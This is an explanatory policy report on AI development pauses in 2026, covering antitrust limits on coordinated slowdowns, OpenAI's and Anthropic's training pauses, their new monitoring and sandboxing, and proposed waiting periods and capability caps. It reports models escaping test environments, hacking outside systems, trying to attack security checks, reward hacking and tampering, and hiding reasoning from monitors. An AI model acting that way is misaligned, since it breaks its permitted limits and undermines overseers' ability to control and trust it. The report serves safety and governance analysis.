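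The Internet Governance Project, a research group, doubts that better verification would solve the problem. It argues that the hard part is getting rival states to join an institution that would inspect their software and chips. Even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, the others might have no way to make it stop. This objection is strongest for China and the United States. It is weaker for American companies, because the US government could punish a company that cheated if Congress gave it the power.

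### Whether competition law blocks an agreement

Without such a law, companies that agreed to slow down together would face a serious legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce, and anyone who proves harm from such an agreement can recover three times the damage. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty lists agreements to limit "technical development" among those it prohibits.

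Good intentions are a weak defense in US antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that question to Congress. Regulators have also punished companies for agreeing to hold technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would differ in that it would delay a dangerous technology rather than a safer one. European law allows some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers, but no court has decided whether a safety pause would qualify.

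Antitrust law allows several steps short of a joint pause. A company may slow down on its own, and it may publish its conditions for doing so, as Anthropic has, provided the announcement isn't a disguised offer to coordinate with rivals. Competitors may do safety research together and jointly lobby for a law that binds them all. They can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but a favorable answer would mean only that the department doesn't currently intend to sue. Customers and excluded competitors could still go to court. An exemption from Congress would remove that risk for an agreement between companies, and a statutory cap would make the agreement unnecessary.

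## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026

A company can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did in the summer of 2026 when they paused part of their training. Both had discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its records and on July 30 reported three cases of unauthorized access. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

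The pauses lasted only weeks, and neither company halted all its training. They are still some of the best evidence of what a frontier developer loses by slowing down. But the two companies paused at about the same time, so neither slowed down while its closest rival continued at full speed.

### What stopped and what continued

Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, including Astra, later sold as GPT-6 Astra.

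OpenAI added restrictions on August 7 because it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security rules.

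When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28 but kept some smaller experiments on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued throughout the pause. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

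Anthropic disclosed its own pause on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped using higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It had also paused outside hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

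| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Freezes changes to training environments for about a month |
| After the July break-in | OpenAI | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Pauses higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Pauses Astra work that misses its new security rules |
| August 28 | OpenAI | Restarts its large reinforcement learning run |
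| August 31 | Anthropic | Reports that most reinforcement learning has resumed |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | OpenAI | Begins to release GPT-6 Astra |

At the time, the two companies seemed to disagree about whether to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted OpenAI's announcement with a 186-page report that Anthropic had published four days earlier. Anthropic argued that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. But if Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks and had mostly ended by August 31, it had probably already stopped some training when it published the report. Anthropic later told Axios that it had used the pause to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized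 actions*).

### How the companies used the time

OpenAI spent much of its pause isolating its research work. It moved untrusted code into stronger sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. It also redesigned its network so that an intruder or a model that took over one service could not reach the internet or other internal networks from there. Safety and alignment research moved to the new environments first. On August 18, a significant number of other Astra jobs were still waiting to move.

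OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its training. Until then it had mainly monitored frontier training runs and models its staff used internally. Under the new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. In the most serious cases, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

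Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so a company with a fixed number of chips gets only 83 percent as much of that work done. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitors one-fifth of its research computing, the monitoring uses the equivalent of two weeks of all research computing each year. If it monitors half, the figure is nearly five weeks. The monitoring could therefore slow OpenAI more than the pause did, since the pause ended and stopped only part of the work.

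Astra behaved much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own safety tests. One test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. The two-week pause could explain at most a small part of the improvement, which OpenAI attributes to several long-running projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training.

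Anthropic built a detector that blocks a model's action when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It adapted the detector for training so that models wouldn't learn to evade it. It also searched the records of recent internal tests and found no model that had broken out of a working sandbox, although models had taken advantage of several faulty settings.

### Anthropic's repairs in April

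Anthropic had already done slower repair work in the spring. A training environment consists of a task and a grader that rewards the model for completing it. If the grader is flawed, the model can learn to get the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of this. By spring, it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning in some runs, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing.

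In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. One group of staff rebuilt the underlying software while others tested and repaired the environments they had made. They flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and allowed those back only after repairing them. Anthropic did not report stopping training, so the freeze may have delayed its models very little.

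An experiment suggests that these repairs matter for safety. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew models could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly. The experiment exaggerates the effect of ordinary flaws, because every environment in it was vulnerable, whereas staff had flagged little more than a tenth of the environments in normal use.

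The month was too short to fix everything. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flagged environments as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the summer's incidents. It can't yet show how much they contributed, because it also blames the setup of the tests.

Starting in early April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The 150 engineers were less than 3 percent of the roughly 5,600 people who listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn in July. Anthropic still released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, so the work in April doesn't seem to have delayed it for long.

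### Whether the pauses cost either company its place

Competitors kept releasing models over the summer, including Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 around the time of OpenAI's pause, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Meta's Muse Spark went from version 1.1 to 1.3 and xAI's Grok from 4.5 to 4.6 between mid-July and early September.

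The first new models after the pauses arrived within days of each other. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on September 1, according to Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026). OpenAI released Astra on September 3 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A limited set of organizations got it first, and OpenAI planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days (Willison, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Anthropic never named the models affected by its pause, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5.1 was one of them.

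On July 17, GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind Fable 5 on the general index published by Artificial Analysis (2026), and Kimi K3 was three points behind Fable 5. Artificial Analysis then made the index harder. The top scores on September 7 were as follows.

| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51 |
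| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 47 |

Neither company had lost its place by early September. Astra put OpenAI in a tie for first place, at about 40 percent of Fable 5.1's cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Without it, OpenAI would have fallen to third among the companies, behind Anthropic and Meta. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argued that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals. The July and September scores aren't directly comparable. The gap between Sol and Fable 5 grew from one point to three, but most of that change probably comes from the new tests.

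The pause caused only part of OpenAI's temporary loss of ground. Sol was already behind Fable 5 in mid-July, and Anthropic and Meta had presumably done most of the work on Opus 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 before OpenAI paused. But OpenAI did lose the chance to release Astra earlier. It acknowledges delaying parts of the model's development and release but hasn't given the original release date. It released Astra 27 days after the August 7 announcement and would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing, so a delay of two to four weeks is a reasonable guess. OpenAI might have held first place alone during those weeks.

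Altman expected the pause to affect later releases more than the next ones, according to The Next Web. That fits, because the large run OpenAI stopped was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI held the run back for more than two weeks, until August 28, but this needn't delay the next model by as long. The researchers could use the time to prepare data, run smaller experiments and find mistakes that would otherwise have slowed the run later.

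OpenAI's delay did almost nothing to postpone the arrival of a model with Astra's general ability, because Anthropic released an equally strong one two days before Astra. It may have postponed the arrival of Astra's hacking ability by a few weeks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, on which Mythos 5 had scored 78 percent. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, a delay separate from the training pause.

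The pauses are also weak evidence of what would happen if one company stopped while its nearest rival didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI both lost some training time during roughly the same weeks, without agreeing to. Google hadn't announced a pause by early September, yet it had no model among the top six. A few weeks of partial delay evidently matter less than the larger differences between companies.

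### Revenue and other costs

The revenue figures are even weaker evidence of harm. ThePrint, citing TIME, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August and OpenAI's at roughly $40 billion. The pause can hardly have caused a $25 billion gap within weeks, because OpenAI kept selling its existing products. The two companies may also count revenue differently.

If OpenAI lost revenue, the main reason was Astra's later release. OpenAI takes in about $40 billion a year, or $770 million a week. If releasing Astra four weeks earlier would have raised revenue by 5 percent during those weeks, the delay cost about $150 million. The 5 percent is an assumption, but an increase is plausible because Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as Sol.

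OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost" and delayed frontier research, but it has not published a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also pays for its new monitoring itself instead of charging customers for it. Anthropic gave up most new product features for part of the spring, but its revenue was still higher than OpenAI's in August.

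Neither company was publicly traded, though both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thinks a listed company's stock would probably have moved sharply after an announcement like OpenAI's. Pausing can also help a company keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the pause. OpenAI had already lost its heads of ethics and safety systems, among others.

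Government decisions make the pauses' commercial effect even harder to isolate. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the administration was restricting frontier models with few clear rules. Customers who switched companies that summer may have been responding to these interruptions rather than to the training pauses.

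### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, between OpenAI's first disclosure and Anthropic's, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Nolan reports that they wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that a deliberate slowdown would require. They gave competition as their reason for involving governments, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

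A first-day copy of the signature list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes a count of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or 9.8, 3.3 and 1.9 percent of staff based on LinkedIn's employee numbers. Very few people from xAI seem to have signed.

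Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI had also helped shape its wording, according to Axios. OpenAI endorsed the letter cautiously, placing the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

The signers disagreed about how much slowing they wanted. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40 percent, wanted time for better methods of looking inside models, independent audits and stronger defenses against biological attacks. Both could sign because the letter asked only for the ability to slow down. The Decoder also noted the signers' disagreements.

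Some critics thought the letter too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, objected that security measures and oversight would be useless against AI that rapidly improved itself. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, went further, arguing that nobody at a frontier company should do capabilities research. He thinks the danger is now great enough for a company to stop alone, and that this would make it easier for others to follow. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi was not yet ready to agree with Irving but had become less confident that he was wrong.

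The summer's pauses only weakly support Irving's second claim. Anthropic disclosed its pause 13 days after OpenAI did, but that pause had started weeks earlier, in response to Anthropic's own incidents. As of September 2, no other leading company had announced a pause.

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success for the letter, and hoped that companies would act before a loss of control next time. The letter can't have caused everything OpenAI did, because the company's first restrictions came immediately after the break-in, which it had disclosed the week before the letter appeared. OpenAI had also committed in its own framework to halt development at the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards. TechSpot suggested another possible motive, which was that Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened action in the Senate if the companies did not respond.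 But Sanders posted about this on August 10, too late to have influenced the restrictions OpenAI announced on August 7.

### Why critics call the pauses ad hoc

Most safety experts who commented welcomed the pauses but did not want to rely on companies to repeat them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called them a good first step but thought that serious preventive controls were still missing. He asked for pacing that is predictable and verifiable across the frontier, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre also wanted more than a unilateral, temporary pause (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

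Outsiders had no way to check either pause while it was happening. OpenAI never said when its slowdown began, and it announced the two-week pause in the past tense. Anthropic did not publish exact dates or name the models involved. METR, an independent evaluation group, worked with OpenAI on a review of the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic planned a similar review. Such reviews can establish why a model misbehaved, but they don't show whether a company stopped the training runs it said it had.

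A pause in one kind of training also differs from a compute cap because a company could use the chips from the paused run for other experiments and lose little speed. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and neither company claimed that its total use of computing power fell. To verify a slowdown, an inspector would need to know how much computing power the company used before and during the pause, and for what.

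One commenter on *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suspected that the company's finances influenced the decision. Postponing an expensive run could save OpenAI money, but the company also took on ongoing monitoring costs, which makes the explanation less convincing. Without spending figures, nobody outside the company can rule it out.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the length of a pause matters less than whether a company takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. OpenAI's restart on August 28 partly fits this idea, because the company had first put new security requirements in place. But OpenAI wrote those requirements and decided for itself when it had met them. Freedman expects the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned. Anthropic announced a minimum length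 when it delayed its next model in November, which gives outsiders a date to check.

Neither company claimed that acting alone was enough. Altman wrote that OpenAI would act unilaterally until the field agreed on shared standards. Anthropic distinguished a company's own decisions to put safety first from pacing across the industry, which it said needs verification and government involvement.

Game theory partly supports that demand. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes a model in which companies are unsure whether their rivals are rational. If they trust each other very little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. Clark concludes that companies need to share information about their progress and give others a way to check it. The summer's announcements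 included some information, but they came only after most of the paused work had resumed or was about to.

In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 3, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. Such an agreement would run into the antitrust problem unless the federal government approved it. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond suggested using the Defense Production Act, which can protect approved agreements among companies from antitrust claims. Under his proposal, the companies would follow common rules for delays and fund an independent body to test models and monitor how the companies use them internally. Hammond acknowledged that this would leave China out.

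## Anthropic's six-week training delay and the waiting-period proposal

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had slowed down again, this time without an incident to prompt it. Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to research better ones. Amodei asked Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry. The AI Futures Project estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would postpone dangerous capabilities by more than the six-week pretraining delay would.

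### Amodei's case for slowing down without stopping

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

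In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, Amodei thought it made little sense. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, so extra time is now more useful. Amodei believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment.

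The September essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with outside evaluators. Amodei conceded that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

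In the November essay, Amodei rules out a full stop. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrated this reasoning with rough numbers. If AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60 percent when a rival does, Anthropic makes things worse by stopping alone. The conclusion depends on Anthropic being right that it is more careful than its rivals, who might believe the same about themselves.

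### What Anthropic delayed and what continued

Anthropic wants the extra weeks mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

The company made other changes that could also slow it down. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were now moving too, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, which delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026) treated this step as the main news in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced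 AI models to improve safety*. As with Mythos Preview, though, holding a finished model back from customers doesn't slow research if staff can still use it.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's recent pace supports this. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in about twelve.

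Anthropic's scaling policy probably didn't require the delay. Constantin reports that Anthropic had recently said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, but its promise to delay depends on having a clear lead, and its rivals were a few months behind at most. Amodei also presented the decision as voluntary.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors who expected Anthropic to fall behind its competitors would hardly have pushed the shares up that far.

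One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and planned to spend those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. The outside evaluators might also be able to check the claim, but the public can't because Anthropic hasn't published the original training schedule.

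### Why six weeks buys two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The figure is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run but not the research behind it. Its staff can still test new methods on smaller models and use existing versions of Claude to write code. When the large run begins in January, it can include six more weeks of improvements. Anthropic loses the help its researchers would have received from the new model during the six extra weeks they must use the old one.

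A simple formula, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, shows how this loss can come to days. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction g. If it arrives 42 days late, the company misses 42 × g days' worth of research at the old speed and later makes it up at the new speed:

delay = 42g / (1 + g)

If the new model speeds up research by 6 percent, the delay is about two and a half days. If it speeds up research by 50 percent, the delay is 14 days. The delay approaches the full six weeks only if the new model would do nearly all the research. A pause of the same length therefore delays progress more later on, when each new model contributes more to building the next.

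### Why a wait before every model adds up

The proposed waiting period would temporarily keep a new model out of the research that produces its successor, giving people some time to examine it first. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction without stopping it. He notes that companies have used AI in their own research for years, for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. He wants the law to prevent the other extreme, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. An agency could extend the wait well beyond 90 days.

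The AI Futures Project measured the effect on two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and measured the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone.

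| Wait before research use | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

The delays can be longer than a single waiting period because each model starts helping with research late, which delays its successor, and the successor then has its own waiting period. The delays are still much shorter than all the waiting periods combined because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

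Suppose that research speed doubles every 60 days when a company uses each new model immediately. With a wait of w days, today's research depends on the models of w days ago. Once the rule has been in force for a while, research speed grows at a steady daily rate r that satisfies

r = (ln 2 / 60) × e^(−rw)

| Wait (days) | Days per doubling | Days for three doublings | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
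| 0 | 60 | 180 | 0 |
| 14 | 69 | 207 | 27 |
| 60 | 94 | 281 | 101 |
| 90 | 107 | 322 | 142 |

The inputs are only illustrative, but the delays are close to the AI Futures Project's figures for white-collar work. Longer waits gain less delay per day of waiting, because slower progress leaves the models on hold less far ahead of those in use. In Gould and Bostock's results, too, a wait about four times as long produces a delay about three and a half times as long. To gain a full year in this illustration, a company would have to wait about nine and a half months before using each model. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a similar rule, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could assist AI research.

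All the forecasts are highly uncertain. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are medians of wide distributions. Gould and Bostock used a version of the same model, so their agreement with those forecasts isn't independent confirmation. If AI contributes less to research than the model assumes, a wait would gain less time, though there would also be less runaway progress to slow.

### Which models would have to wait

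The AI Futures Project assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's voluntary wait covers only models that advance the frontier, and Amodei's proposed law would cover only those with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could make a series of upgrades, each too small to be significant by itself, and use each one the day it is ready.

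The design in annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), published earlier in November, avoids this problem. The developer compares each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small upgrades eventually add up to one that requires a new wait. The developer then files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff may use that version only for safety testing, though they may keep training it. The post argues that a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and let unused research ideas pile up, creating an overhang.

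Rules also differ in whether customers have to wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes an internal lag, which applies only inside the company, from a uniform lag, which also covers outside use. With only an internal lag, a company could sell a model on the day it finished training, and a foreign rival could use that model for research, or distill it, while its maker was still waiting to use it internally. A uniform lag prevents this but delays revenue. Anthropic's current pause on general releases has much the same effect while it lasts.

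*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a waiting period requires audited records of how a company uses its computing power. An auditor who knows when a model finished training still can't tell whether staff used it before the waiting period ended, because the company could run it on chips that nobody monitors.

### Whether the delays fit inside the lead

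If only Anthropic keeps up a 14-day wait, it falls about two weeks behind its own schedule by the time AI research is fully automated, and about four weeks behind by the later milestone. In Epoch AI's scores from last winter, American companies overtook one another's best public models after two to eleven weeks. Anthropic could therefore lose first place in a close race, and a competitor would then reach dangerous capabilities almost as early. Anthropic still gains some practice with the method, which Lifland counts as a benefit.

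A federal law would remove the problem of competition between American companies, but not competition with China. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, while the AI Futures Project estimated four to eight months in August. If the lead is six months and Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, a 60-to-90-day wait would shrink the lead by 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. If half of Chinese progress depends on the United States, the lead would shrink by only about two months. The proposed law would therefore probably leave the United States ahead, though only narrowly if Chinese progress is independent.

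Amodei, however, hopes for an "extra year or two." With the same six-month lead and half-dependent rival, a one-year delay would let China catch up, and a two-year delay would require a one-year lead. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not gain that much time anyway. Another provision of Amodei's proposed law would let the government block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That could gain more time, but how much depends on where officials set the thresholds. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on research compute, and Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap would gain a year.

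Lifland thinks even two years wouldn't be enough. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research, because researchers aren't close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. America's lead isn't that long, so the group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

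Amodei's September plan includes talks with China, but Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and neither can reliably estimate how long it will take. Amodei's plan has little downside if a year of careful work is enough, but otherwise the United States would have used up much of its lead and would have less time left to negotiate.

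Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful work solves most safety problems with today's systems but objects that Amodei merely asserts this will remain true. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as tighter chip controls.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared capability limits

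OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

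OpenAI wants shared rules because a cautious company may otherwise fall behind. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of a closed test environment, and it says this came at "a real competitive cost". A shared limit would reduce that disadvantage, since a company that stopped at the threshold would know its competitors had to stop there too. But as with any cap, followers could catch up while the leader waited, and a Chinese company that hadn't accepted the limit could go past it.

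OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining:

loss = −average of log p(next token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would set a minimum that models may not go below. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would also account for training methods that get better results from the same number of chips. For this reason, Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute.

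Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but found three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

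Companies could also easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining alone to lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

Ivanov's analysis of open-weight models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, supports the objection about later training. It found that models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress and delay a given capability by up to six months for each year it was in force. The effect could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into improvements the limit didn't restrict.

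Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures could be combined with Amodei's waiting period, which needs a test of whether a new model is capable enough to have to wait.

OpenAI's proposal was the closest any rival came to a response that week, but it included no delay or waiting period to match Anthropic's. Constantin reports that a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models. By December 5, no other leading company was known to have adopted the 14-day wait.

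## Plans for a leading company to spend its lead on safety

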